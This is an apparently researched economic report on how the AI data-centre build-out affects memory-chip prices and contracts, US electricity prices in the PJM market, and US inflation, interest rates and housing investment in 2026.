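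The research firm IDC expected worldwide PC shipments to fall 11.3% in 2026 and average prices to rise 18.3%. Together, those figures mean buyers would spend about 5% more in total and get 11% fewer computers. Samsung was also hurt as a buyer of its own memory chips. Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*, reports that Samsung's phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter because of rising costs. Its chip division made 106.5 trillion won in the same quarter.

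Small manufacturers also could not always get chips even when they had the money. W5 Technologies, which makes communications equipment for the American military, had servers on order for months. Days after saying the servers were on the way, the supplier sent them to a more important customer. W5 found replacements from three smaller firms for an extra $2,000. Others paid far more. A developer of driver-assistance systems had to pay up to 40 times its budgeted price for one component, and it couldn't pass the cost on to the carmakers it supplies. Blackmagic Design, an Australian maker of video equipment, raised the price of its top product from about $120,000 to about $175,000 within a year. Purism, which makes privacy-focused phones and computers, was searching eBay every day and buying batches of as few as five chips.

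### Contracts that reserve supply years ahead

Memory buyers used to rely on informal promises or on agreements that often covered a single year. Large buyers now sign contracts for up to five years. According to a Citi analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, memory makers want 25% to 30% of the purchase cost in advance, or help paying for a new factory.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Micron had signed 16 take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay whether or not they still want the chips. By September it had 26, with $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments. The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* puts the remaining revenue from them at about $150 billion. Some newer contracts run to 2031 or beyond, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*.

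The South Korean makers have made at least as much use of long contracts. SK hynix (2026) reports contracts with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that Samsung had signed contracts with ten large customers by October and was negotiating with ten more. Samsung wants long contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030.

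SK hynix also describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but the company counts volumes that customers are still negotiating as well as those under contract, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. A good part of that output has no signed agreement.

If contract holders get everything they signed for, the whole shortage falls on firms without contracts. Suppose buyers want 100 units at the current price, half of them under contract, and factories can make only 90. The buyers without contracts then have to share 40 units instead of 50, so a 10% shortage becomes a 20% cut for them.

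They also face more of the price increase. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports that long contracts cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, so once those prices reach their caps, only buyers without such contracts pay any further increase. A firm that buys a few dozen chips at a time can't prepay for five years' supply. Even large buyers may be too late. When Elon Musk offered Samsung a long commitment and then help with financing new factories, Samsung's chairman reportedly answered both times that everybody else was offering the same.

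Some buyers outside the AI industry also have contracts. Nine of Micron's first 16 contract customers were smaller automotive suppliers, and Samsung has extended its agreements to makers of phones, cars and network equipment. The contracts also help to expand supply, since a chipmaker with guaranteed sales takes less risk in building a factory. But they mostly favour companies large enough to commit years ahead, and AI data-centre operators are the largest of those.

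### Does OpenAI take 40% of the world's DRAM?

Many accounts of the shortage blame OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for buying 40% of the world's DRAM. The figure goes back to 1 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) said in an announcement about Stargate, its data-centre programme, that Samsung and SK hynix planned to scale up production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* compared that target with worldwide capacity of about 2.25 million wafers a month in 2025, which gives 40%.

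The 40% figure comes from dividing a future target of 900,000 wafers by present capacity. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by half between 2026 and 2028, and on that basis the target would be at most about 27% of the total. OpenAI had not ordered the wafers. Clubic describes the agreements as letters of intent with no binding purchase, and The National treats the number as future demand, not memory that OpenAI had removed from the market. In late October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives in South Korea. In its account of the meeting, Samsung still referred to the letter of intent and announced no new supply deal. The 40% figure is also hard to square with the estimate that all data centres together take 70%, because it would leave only 30% for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and every other operator.

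The announcement may still have pushed prices up by frightening other buyers into ordering early. Samsung raised some prices by as much as 60% between September and November 2025. But DRAM prices had been rising since February 2025, long before the letters, and OpenAI's later cutbacks made little visible difference. When the company cancelled a large data-centre extension in March 2026, PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices* found that some kits in the shops were cheaper, while the prices of others only fluctuated.

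An apparent saving in memory had no lasting effect on prices either. In the same month, Google published TurboQuant, a method that cuts part of the memory a running AI model needs to as little as a sixth. Some distributors sold off stock and DDR5 spot prices fell by nearly 30% in a month, but by November prices were more than 60% above that low. TurboQuant was a laboratory result that covered only part of a model's memory, so this is a weak test of whether efficiency reduces demand for hardware.

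### When supply might catch up

New memory factories take years to build and equip, then a few more quarters to reach full output. Micron expects the first wafers from its next plants in mid-2027 and from a further group in mid-2028. SK hynix will bring the first phase of its Yongin site into full operation in 2027. Micron forecasts that industry supply will grow a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, which compounds to roughly the 50% growth that Counterpoint expects in DRAM capacity. That would be a large expansion for this industry, but still far slower than the growth Epoch AI projects for AI chips.

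The makers could afford to build more. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, less than that division's profit in the third quarter alone, and SK hynix is returning about 100 trillion won to its shareholders this year. They hold back because they remember the last glut. In 2023 Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half, as Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026) reports, and SK hynix lost 7.73 trillion won. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that SK hynix is now hedging by putting up the shells of new factories early, opening the clean rooms inside them in stages, and installing machines only as demand requires.

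Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, Samsung expects tight supply through 2028, and Micron expects both 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026. All three are selling long-term contracts, which customers are more likely to sign if they fear years of scarcity. TrendForce, which does not sell memory, expects the market to weaken sooner. UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* reports that in TrendForce's main scenario, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In a scenario that is worse for the makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

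TrendForce has underestimated price rises during this shortage. It initially forecast a rise of 8–13% for the last quarter of 2025, but prices rose 45–50%. In January 2026 it forecast a rise of 55–60% for the first quarter, but prices rose 93–98%.

NAND is already getting cheaper. One widely traded type fell from $21.20 in mid-August 2026 to $13.79 in late November as buyers cut back and Chinese makers expanded, according to HeadTopics' *HBM 가격 급등, 낸드플래시 하락세...메모리 반도체 양극화 심화*. DRAM spot prices slipped in early November, after the American midterm elections raised doubts about how many data centres would be built, and Micron's shares fell 17.5% in a day. In earlier downturns, contract prices fell a few months after spot prices, but many contracts now have price floors, and Micron's contracts guarantee it margins above its past peaks. Large customers may therefore keep paying high prices well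 after spot prices have fallen.

### How much of household spending it touches

The shortage meets this report's definition of single-market disruption. The average price of DRAM rose about 4.5-fold within a year, and other users cut back. Companies sold fewer PCs and put less memory in many of the devices they sold.

Its direct effect on living standards is small by comparison. TrendForce forecasts DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027, 69% above 2026, and 2026 revenue was 345% above that of 2025. The world therefore spent about $680 billion on DRAM in 2026 and $150 billion in 2025, an increase of about $530 billion. If 30% of that increase went into products other than data centres, their buyers paid about $160 billion more. Households worldwide spend very roughly $65 trillion a year, so the extra cost is around 0.25% of their budgets. NAND adds to this, but even if the whole $419 billion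 that TrendForce forecasts for 2027 were an increase, the total would stay below 0.5%, assuming the same 30% share.

The effect on a family's budget is also small. Suppose a household that spends $60,000 a year buys a MacBook and two iPhones every three years. At the new prices it pays $300 to $700 more for each set, or about 0.2% to 0.4% of its spending over the three years. The share is larger for people on low incomes, who may also have less choice, because the research firm Gartner forecasts that PCs under €450 will disappear by 2028, according to Clubic. Even if data-centre operators also passed all their extra memory costs on to the public, the burden would be only about 1.5% of household spending, so the effect on general inflation is limited.

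## Electricity for data centres in the United States

Nearly all households buy electricity and few can delay buying it, whereas they buy little memory, and mostly inside other products. According to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, after more than doubling their consumption in five years, and could use 9% to 17% by 2030. Whether this growth raises electricity prices for everyone else depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has when the new demand arrives.

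### Two opposite effects on a bill

Much of an electricity bill pays for lines and substations, which cost about the same however much power they carry. A utility that spends $10 billion a year on them and sells 100 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) has fixed costs of 10 cents per kWh. If data centres buy another 10 billion kWh and the existing grid can deliver it, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kWh. Other customers' bills then go down, unless the price of the power itself rises by more than 0.9 cents per kWh.

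Data centres may well have raised electricity prices, because of the way wholesale markets set them. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers from generators until it has enough power, then pays every accepted generator the price of the last offer it took. That offer may come from an efficient gas plant on a mild night, but on a hot afternoon it may come from an old one that burns far more fuel. If a data centre's demand forces the operator to accept a more expensive offer, the price rises for all the power sold in that hour.

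According to Watten and colleagues, as long as nothing stops companies from building new capacity, extra demand lowers the average price of electricity if serving that demand costs less per kWh, including fuel and new plants, than the average customer already pays. They expect this was true nearly everywhere in the recent past, but warn that equipment shortages could reverse it.

### How PJM pays plants to be available

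PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid market in the United States. It serves 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the country. PJM pays generators for the power they produce. It also holds capacity auctions, in which plants compete to be paid for being available in a future year. Customers who promise to use less power on request can bid too. PJM forecasts that year's peak demand, adds a reserve, and pays all the winners the same price per megawatt per day. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

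In an invented market that needs 100 gigawatts (GW), the owners of plants totalling 101 GW offer to keep them available for $50 per megawatt-day or less. The next few gigawatts would come from old plants that need expensive repairs, and their owners ask for $300. At 100 GW the price is $50, and the yearly bill is 100,000 megawatts × $50 × 365, or $1.8 billion. If new data centres raise the requirement to 102 GW, the price rises to $300 for every plant, and the yearly bill rises to $11.2 billion.

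Demand has grown by 2%, while the bill has risen sixfold. The data centres pay only about $0.2 billion of the bill, while the other customers pay $9.1 billion more than before for the same service. Most of that money goes to plants that would have run anyway. The supply elasticity is about 0.01, which is even lower than the rough figure for memory chips.

The real auctions have had similar results. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results below, along with estimates of the price without the cap that PJM and the governors of its states agreed on.

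| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Estimated price without the cap | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | – | $10.9 billion |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | – | $3.9 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

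The total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have long contracts and so avoid the auction price. Data centres also aren't the only reason for the jump in 2025/26. That year PJM began crediting each plant only with the capacity it can be relied on to deliver when the risk of a shortage is highest. Suppliers offered 11% more capacity on paper than in the previous auction, partly because a large Virginia utility's zone had joined, but PJM credited them with 9% less.

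### The data centres' share

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that the $16.4 billion in charges for 2028/29 would have been $6.3 billion (38%) lower without data centres. It estimates that charges over the last four auctions would have been $29.4 billion (46%) lower. Data centres accounted for about 8 GW of the demand forecast used in the first of those four auctions and 21 GW in the last.

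Data centres also pay part of these charges. They make up roughly 13% of the peak demand forecast for 2028/29. If they pay the same share of the charges, other customers will pay about $14.3 billion, compared with $10.1 billion without data centres. The difference is a little over $4 billion a year, or about $60 per person in the region, though businesses will pay some of it.

Many of the data centres in the forecast don't exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the monitor found that forecasts of speculative projects had raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres had raised them by only 4%. The association has an interest in this result because its members pay these prices. Still, demand that may never arrive has already cost other buyers money, as did the orders that rivals expected from OpenAI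 in the memory market.

Capacity is only one part of the wholesale price. The trade news site Utility Dive (2026) reports that the total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 46% in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier, to $116.53 per megawatt-hour. The monitor attributes $10.48 of that total, or 9%, to data centres' effect on capacity charges. This excludes any effect they had on energy prices or transmission costs, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, data centres can't explain the whole increase. Power cost $191 per megawatt-hour in January 2026, and without that month the average for the first half of the year would have been about $96 instead of $114.50.

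An average American household uses about 10,800 kWh a year, so $10.48 per megawatt-hour comes to $113 a year if the utility passes all of it on. That is 0.2% of the budget of a household that spends $60,000 a year. The entire 46% rise would cost about $400, which is 0.7% of that budget, or 1.6% for a household that spends $25,000 and uses the same amount of power. Some businesses face a steeper increase. Utility Dive reports that one energy executive expects the monthly capacity charge of a 10-megawatt industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

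### Studies that reach opposite answers

The most reassuring evidence comes from Watten and colleagues, who studied residential electricity prices in the 48 mainland states from 2015 to 2024. Two of them work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities help to fund, and one works for the climate-software company Watershed. Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore uses the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres need fibre, so states with more planned highway have more data centres. This link should have nothing to do with electricity prices once the study allows for population and economic output.

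By this method, 10% more data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0.1% to 1.2%. The result depends heavily on the highway plan. Simply comparing each state with itself over time gives an effect close to zero. The plan also never changes, so the method can't rule out that some other lasting difference between states, such as their size, affects both highways and grid costs. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimated effect is half as large. The paper's figure of a 6% total saving for the average customer in those years uses the estimate for the whole decade. The estimate for the shorter period gives about 3%.

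In *Certificates without Electrons?*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) estimate that the extra electricity demand around the release of a large AI model raises wholesale prices by 25.39% in PJM's ComEd zone, around Chicago, but by only 1.89% in the AEP zone, which includes parts of Ohio and West Virginia. They treated each release as a sudden rise in demand near the developer's data centres. Using hourly output from fossil-fuel plants between 2021 and 2023, they compared plants within 20 miles of AI data centres with plants elsewhere, and found that output near the data centres rose around the releases. They then divided the extra demand by each zone's supply elasticity to estimate the price increases. They expect a household in the Chicago area to pay about 13% more, since retail prices only partly follow wholesale prices.

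The Chicago figure deserves little weight. The study does not measure the price increase directly, and it could not trace any model's training to a site inside PJM. It also lists the zone's supply elasticity as 31.64, which under the paper's formula means that a 25% price rise would require demand to grow by about 800%. Demand did not grow that much, so either the elasticity is in another unit or the calculation contains an error.

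*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the cheapest way to expand the Texas grid to serve 371 announced or existing data-centre projects, totalling 38.9 GW by 2030. In the model, household power costs 1.64 cents more per kWh in the summer half of the year, or about $15 a month at average American consumption. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the other 32%. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

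If developers built only a quarter of the announced capacity, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, down from 1.12, because in the model the price depends mainly on the cost of new plants, and even modest growth requires some new plants. The result is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it seems to leave out the saving that Watten and colleagues emphasise, since it counts what households pay towards new lines but not what data centres would pay towards the old ones.

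### Cryptocurrency mining in New York and China

Cryptocurrency miners run warehouses full of computers to earn coins such as Bitcoin. Like data centres, they use a lot of power and employ few people. Their effect on electricity prices is easier to isolate because their demand follows the price of Bitcoin, which doesn't depend on how much electricity a town in New York State needs. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) uses this to separate the miners' effect on electricity prices from other causes.

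In upstate New York, cryptocurrency mining cost households an extra $204 million a year (an average of $88 each) and small businesses an extra $92 million (an average of $168 each). Local governments collected almost $40 million more in taxes, which offset about 14% of the loss. Customers could do little to avoid the higher prices, and a 10% price rise led households to use only about 0.7% less power and small businesses 1.7% less.

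The same study covers China, where provinces fixed the price of electricity, so a shortage led to rationing. In 52 inland cities, business investment fell by 19% a year after miners arrived, wages by 10% and local output by 8%. These effects are very large, and the method can't fully rule out other events that hit the mining cities at the same time. Even effects half as large would suggest that rationing harms a local economy far more than a higher price does. A 5% fall in wages across a whole country for a year would count as severe disruption unless prices fell too.

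### How far the results fit together

| Study | Place and period | Price measured | Effect of the new demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Average household price | 0.4% lower for 10% more data-centre capacity |
| Golden and colleagues | PJM, model releases to 2023 | Wholesale price over a few months | 2% to 25% higher, depending on the zone |
| Benetton and colleagues | Upstate New York | Local electricity price | $88 a year more per household |
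| Market monitor's estimate, reported by Utility Dive | PJM, January to July 2026 | Wholesale price, capacity charges only | $10.48 per megawatt-hour higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, scenario for 2030 | Household cost in summer | 1.64 cents per kWh higher |

The findings of the EPRI paper and PJM's market monitor differ mostly because they cover different periods. American electricity demand fell slightly between 2014 and 2020 and grew by only 1.5% a year from 2021 to 2024, so most grids had spare capacity. PJM's region-wide capacity price never exceeded $50 from mid-2022 until the end of the EPRI paper's data. Plants began to receive $269.92 in June 2025, too late to affect the paper's results. Both findings can be right, since the EPRI paper's may hold for a grid with spare capacity and the monitor's for a grid without it.

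Golden and colleagues' data fall within the same decade as the EPRI paper's, so timing can't explain why their findings differ. They differ because they measure different prices. Wholesale prices respond to a rise in demand within hours, while household prices change slowly because they average the costs of lines, old plants and long contracts. The New York study also measures a quick response, before anyone could add plants or lines. Building new capacity can reverse the price increase over several years.

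Demand from a self-improving AI would probably grow much faster than data-centre demand did between 2015 and 2024, so PJM's recent experience is the better guide. Even in PJM, electricity doesn't yet meet the definition of single-market disruption. The capacity price has risen elevenfold since 2024/25, but the full wholesale price has not doubled, and total power use was 2% higher in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

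### Why high prices have brought little new supply

In the auction for 2028/29, the capped price of $325 attracted only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought. The region fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of the 20% target. PJM sets that target so that supply runs short about once in ten years. A smaller reserve makes blackouts more likely, though PJM (2026) points out that it does not make them certain.

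New power plants take too long to build. Developers now wait five to seven years for a new gas turbine, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). PJM held its latest auction about 23 months before the delivery year, and even its normal schedule allows only a little over three years. A company that decided to build a gas plant because of the auction price could not finish it in time to earn that price. Wind and solar farms are quicker to build, but permits and local opposition can delay them for years. Transformers are also scarce, and a finished plant still needs a grid connection. PJM is working through a backlog of connection applications and has created a temporary fast track for up to ten large projects. Late transmission upgrades have also limited how much power some parts of the region can import.

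Owners of existing plants have another reason not to build more. In the invented market, a company with 20 GW of plants earns $2.2 billion a year at the price of $300. If it built the missing 2 GW and the price went back to $50, it would earn $0.4 billion from 22 GW. Crosier and colleagues call this effect cannibalisation, and in their model it can stop investment altogether while demand is still growing. If no new supply is built, the wholesale price in their model of Texas doubles in ten years.

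A new power company has no old plants to protect, but the data centres it expects to supply may never be built. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report for the state of New Jersey, this uncertainty and PJM's plans to change its market rules make investment unattractive. Memory-chip makers fear a glut for similar reasons.

The price cap may make this worse, since PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment. But removing it would have added very little supply in the short run. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, charges rose by $13.3 billion and the auction secured only 77 more megawatts, at about $173 million each. PJM assumed that plant owners would have made the same offers either way, so the simulation can't show the effect of a higher price over several years. Utility Dive reports that, by the monitor's estimate, the cap saved customers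 $13.1 billion in the previous two auctions.

### Who pays, and who switches off

On 4 March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect other electricity customers from the costs of their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction at the same price. Bowring wants data centres to bring their own generation or to buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction. Only new plants could sell in that auction, so data centres would no longer bid up the price of capacity from existing plants.

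PJM has chosen a milder approach. In July 2026 it planned a one-off purchase of capacity to cover the shortfall, and a scheme called "Connect and Manage", which would let large new customers join the grid if they cut their use when supplies are tight. Its staff have also suggested that large customers put up financial security for the capacity they expect to need, which would discourage speculative forecasts. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have addressed the same problem with minimum bills or long contracts for large new customers, so that a data centre still pays for the equipment the utility bought to serve it if it closes early or never reaches its planned size.

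Shutting down data centres for a few hours can save far more money than the unused power is worth. If the data centres in the invented market agreed to shut down whenever demand reached its peak, the operator would need only 100 GW, the price would stay at $50, and other customers would keep their $9.1 billion. In the Texas model, once the grid has expanded, prices exceed the legal maximum for only three to nine hours in a season, so fairly short interruptions might be enough. But an AI company would lose some computing work by shutting down, and it may prefer to pay the higher price, since it could probably pay more for power than most users.

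If transmission charges are badly designed, data centres can use this flexibility to shift costs onto other customers. Texas divides the cost of transmission according to how much power each customer draws during four summer peaks. A data centre that switched off for just those peaks would avoid most of the charge, even though it used the lines for the rest of the year. Zhou and colleagues calculate that household prices would rise by 1.87 cents per kWh, instead of 1.64, if data centres were left out of the cost sharing altogether.

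Generating power on site helps more. If new gas plants could be built next to the data centres, the increase in the same model would fall to 0.92 cents, mainly because wholesale prices would rise less. Golden and colleagues also found that power quality got worse around AI data centres after model releases, but improved around those with their own generation. Only 87 of the roughly 12,500 sites in their inventory had on-site generation, and the long wait for turbines will limit how fast others can add it.

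About 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre built near them, according to a Gallup poll that Watten and colleagues cite. Many towns have passed moratoriums, and some state legislators have introduced bills to ban new construction. Utility Dive reports that the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warns that growing opposition could make data-centre projects riskier to lend to. Opponents increasingly complain about utility bills, as well as noise, water use and air pollution. A local ban does little to hold down utility bills, however, because a developer can build elsewhere on the same grid. In PJM's latest auction, every zone from New Jersey to Chicago paid the same $325, wherever the data centres were.

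## Inflation, interest rates and investment in the United States in 2026

By late 2026, the AI build-out was large enough to influence US interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, raised its main rate in September to fight inflation, which its officials attributed partly to AI spending. They also blamed an oil shock and tariffs, so AI's own effect is hard to isolate.

Capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) was $200 billion in 2024 and is on course to approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). The 2027 figure is about 3% of American GDP and nearly a fifth of the $5.5 trillion that businesses and home buyers together invest in a year. Some of the money pays for foreign sites and imported chips, so the demand on American workers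 and factories is smaller than the total. In *Economic Outlook* (2026), the Fed governor Lisa Cook put announced data-centre plans at more than $1.5 trillion, of which companies had carried out only a small part by July.

The United States had few idle workers or machines to absorb this extra spending. In *Navigating Economic Shocks* (2026), Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, compared the unemployment rate of 4.2% with an official estimate of what it would be in an economy in neither boom nor slump, 4.4%. Most of the workers who build data centres therefore have to come from other jobs.

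### Price rises that fade and price rises that spread

The September *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (2026) argued that demand concentrated on a few products raises their relative prices, which should correct themselves, but that demand for construction labour and energy has wider effects.

Memory chips are an example of concentrated demand. Suppose households spend 0.5% of their budgets on the memory chips inside other products, and the price of those chips triples in a year. That adds one percentage point to inflation that year. If the price then stays the same, it adds nothing the next year, and if new factories bring the price down, the fall reduces inflation. A central bank can usually ignore a rise of this kind, because higher interest rates would not speed up the construction of chip factories.

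Almost every builder needs electricians, so when data-centre developers offer them higher pay, housebuilders and hospitals must match it or wait, and they pass the cost on. The electricians also spend their higher wages on things unrelated to AI. Energy costs spread even more widely, since nearly every product takes energy to make or move.

There is good evidence for the concentrated kind. Cook listed chips, other high-tech equipment, software and utilities among the things AI spending had made much more expensive. Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation* reports that Jefferson made the same point in November, singling out consumer products that need memory and other inputs used in data centres.

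The evidence that price pressure has spread beyond the industries that data-centre construction directly affects is newer and less clear. Several officials at the Fed's October meeting said that it had, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*. The governor Christopher Waller has pointed to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and ran at an annual rate of about 3.5% over three months, according to WPXI's *Fed minutes*. Waller also thinks businesses have become more willing to pass on their costs. But oil and tariffs could also have caused both the inflation and this greater willingness.

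Wages, however, give little sign that AI firms' demand for labour is spreading through the economy. If it were, pay growth would be speeding up in many occupations. In the summer, Cook noted that wage growth was still slowing on most measures, and in October most Fed officials judged it about consistent with 2% inflation. Data-centre builders may be an exception, since *Unless you're helping build a data center or have a side hustle* (Pringle, 2026) describes wages outside the AI boom as falling behind prices. So far, competition for workers seems to be limited to a few trades.

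### How much of the inflation comes from AI

The Fed aims for inflation of 2% a year. Inflation was 3.6% in September 2026 by the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures, and had been above the target for more than five years. The excess began before AI spending rose sharply, so AI can at most explain why inflation rose again after falling to 2.3% in April 2025.

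Tariffs raised the price of imports from 2025 onwards, and the war with Iran pushed up oil prices in 2026. At the same time, AI firms were buying more and more equipment. RISMedia's *Notes From Fed Meeting Cite AI, Tariffs and Geopolitical Conflicts* (2026) quotes the minutes of the Fed's September meeting, in which the staff attribute most of the past year's increase in inflation to these three causes. The staff do not say how much each contributed.

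The rise in the prices of core goods, which are goods other than food and energy, sets a rough upper limit on part of AI's effect on inflation. Cook reported that these prices rose at an annual rate of 5% in the first half of 2026, whereas they were drifting down before the pandemic. Core goods make up about a fifth of consumer spending, so a 5% rise adds about one percentage point to inflation. That point includes the effects of AI, tariffs and more expensive oil, which raises the cost of producing and transporting goods. Several officials observed in September that AI's effect on these prices was increasing as the effect of tariffs faded, so AI's share is probably growing.

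The known costs add up to a smaller figure. Higher memory prices cost households worldwide roughly 0.25% to 0.5% of their budgets. Data centres also raise capacity charges in the PJM electricity market, which adds about 0.04% when averaged over the whole country. If American households bear a typical share of the memory costs, the two together account for 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of inflation, between a fifth and a third of the 1.6 points by which September's rate exceeded the target. The sum leaves out processors, software and any effect on building costs, so the full contribution could be considerably larger.

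AI can also raise inflation through share prices, an effect that is even harder to measure and doesn't depend on building data centres. Investors who expect large profits from AI have bid up technology stocks, and shareholders who feel richer spend more on goods and services in general. Jefferson counts this among the ways AI optimism raises demand.

When prices rise faster than pay, most people become poorer, whatever the cause. Economists often treat wage growth of 3% to 3.5% as consistent with 2% inflation. If Fed officials had that range in mind, an hour's pay bought up to about 0.6% less in September than a year earlier. Many households kept spending by saving less or taking on extra work. A fall in purchasing power that lasted a year and affected most people would meet the definition of severe disruption, even at well under 1%. But AI's share of the fall would be too small to meet it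 on its own if wages were otherwise keeping up.

### From waiting to raising rates

The Fed kept its main interest rate at 3.5% to 3.75% through the summer. Cook voted to hold it there in June because tariffs and the oil shock should, in theory, raise prices only once. Cook was already more concerned about AI because spending on it showed no sign of slowing.

On 16 September all the Fed's voting members supported raising interest rates to between 3.75% and 4%, the first rise in three years. Anews' *Most Fed officials see need for another rate hike* (2026) reports that many officials saw higher rates as insurance in case strong demand or further supply shocks kept inflation high. Some of them warned that AI investment could make total demand outgrow supply over the medium term. Two weeks later, Cook called this one of the main worries for 2027 and wondered where the next bottlenecks would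 be, according to CNA's *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*.

In October the committee voted 10–2 to wait. Cook was one of the two who wanted to raise rates again immediately. According to The Standard's *'Almost all' Fed policymakers saw further interest rate hikes as likely*, members of the majority wanted more time to judge whether AI investment would last, among other things. Almost all officials still thought further rises would probably be appropriate. By mid-November traders were nearly certain of a rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.

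AI was not the only reason the Fed raised rates. In October, many more officials mentioned energy than AI. But a central bank already worried about inflation is less able to ignore a surge in demand, so AI spending influenced interest rates more in 2026 than the same spending would have ten years earlier, when inflation was below target.

### Why home buyers pay for data centres

Higher interest rates slow inflation by discouraging borrowing and spending, but AI firms are unlikely to cut back. A company that hopes to earn 20% a year from a data centre, or fears that a rival will overtake it, will still build if its loan costs 7% instead of 6%. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that AI demand was largely beyond the Fed's control. Lichtenberg reports that Donovan thinks the Fed could offset this demand only by pushing the parts of the economy that do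 respond to interest rates close to recession. Those include people with mortgages, car loans and credit-card debt, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff.

A rise in the mortgage rate from 6% to 7% adds about $197 a month, or almost $2,400 a year, to the payments on a new 30-year mortgage of $300,000. That is 4% of the budget of a household that spends $60,000 a year, whereas higher memory prices cost a typical household 0.5% of its budget at most. In late 2026 mortgage rates were above 7%, and WPXI reports that home sales had fallen sharply. Households that already have a fixed-rate mortgage pay nothing extra until they move, and savers gain. Higher rates mostly hurt first-time buyers, who tend to be younger and less wealthy.

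Crowding out can happen even without a central bank. Suppose that savers make $5.5 trillion available for investment each year, and that AI firms want to invest $0.4 trillion more than before, whatever the interest rate. Everyone else was investing $4.9 trillion and can now invest only $4.5 trillion, or 8% less. If each percentage-point rise in interest rates reduces their investment by 5%, rates have to rise by about 1.6 points. The actual increase would be smaller, since higher rates also encourage saving and attract money from abroad.

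### Why total investment has stayed flat

The Minneapolis Fed finds that private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, so AI spending has not simply come on top of other investment. The share going to information-processing equipment has risen, while the share going to housing has fallen, as has, to a lesser extent, the share going to other buildings. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, points out that a country with a great new investment opportunity would normally invest more in total, as the United States did in the 1990s.

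The flat total explains why AI has not pushed interest rates up further, and it is consistent with AI investment crowding out housing. Data-centre developers drive up the cost of building materials, and they may attract money that would have gone into housing. But housing investment may have shrunk for other reasons. Mortgage rates reached almost 8% in October 2023, when the Fed was fighting post-pandemic inflation and AI firms were spending a fraction of what they spend now. In that case, weak housebuilding freed up workers and savings, which AI firms then used. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the investment shares alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

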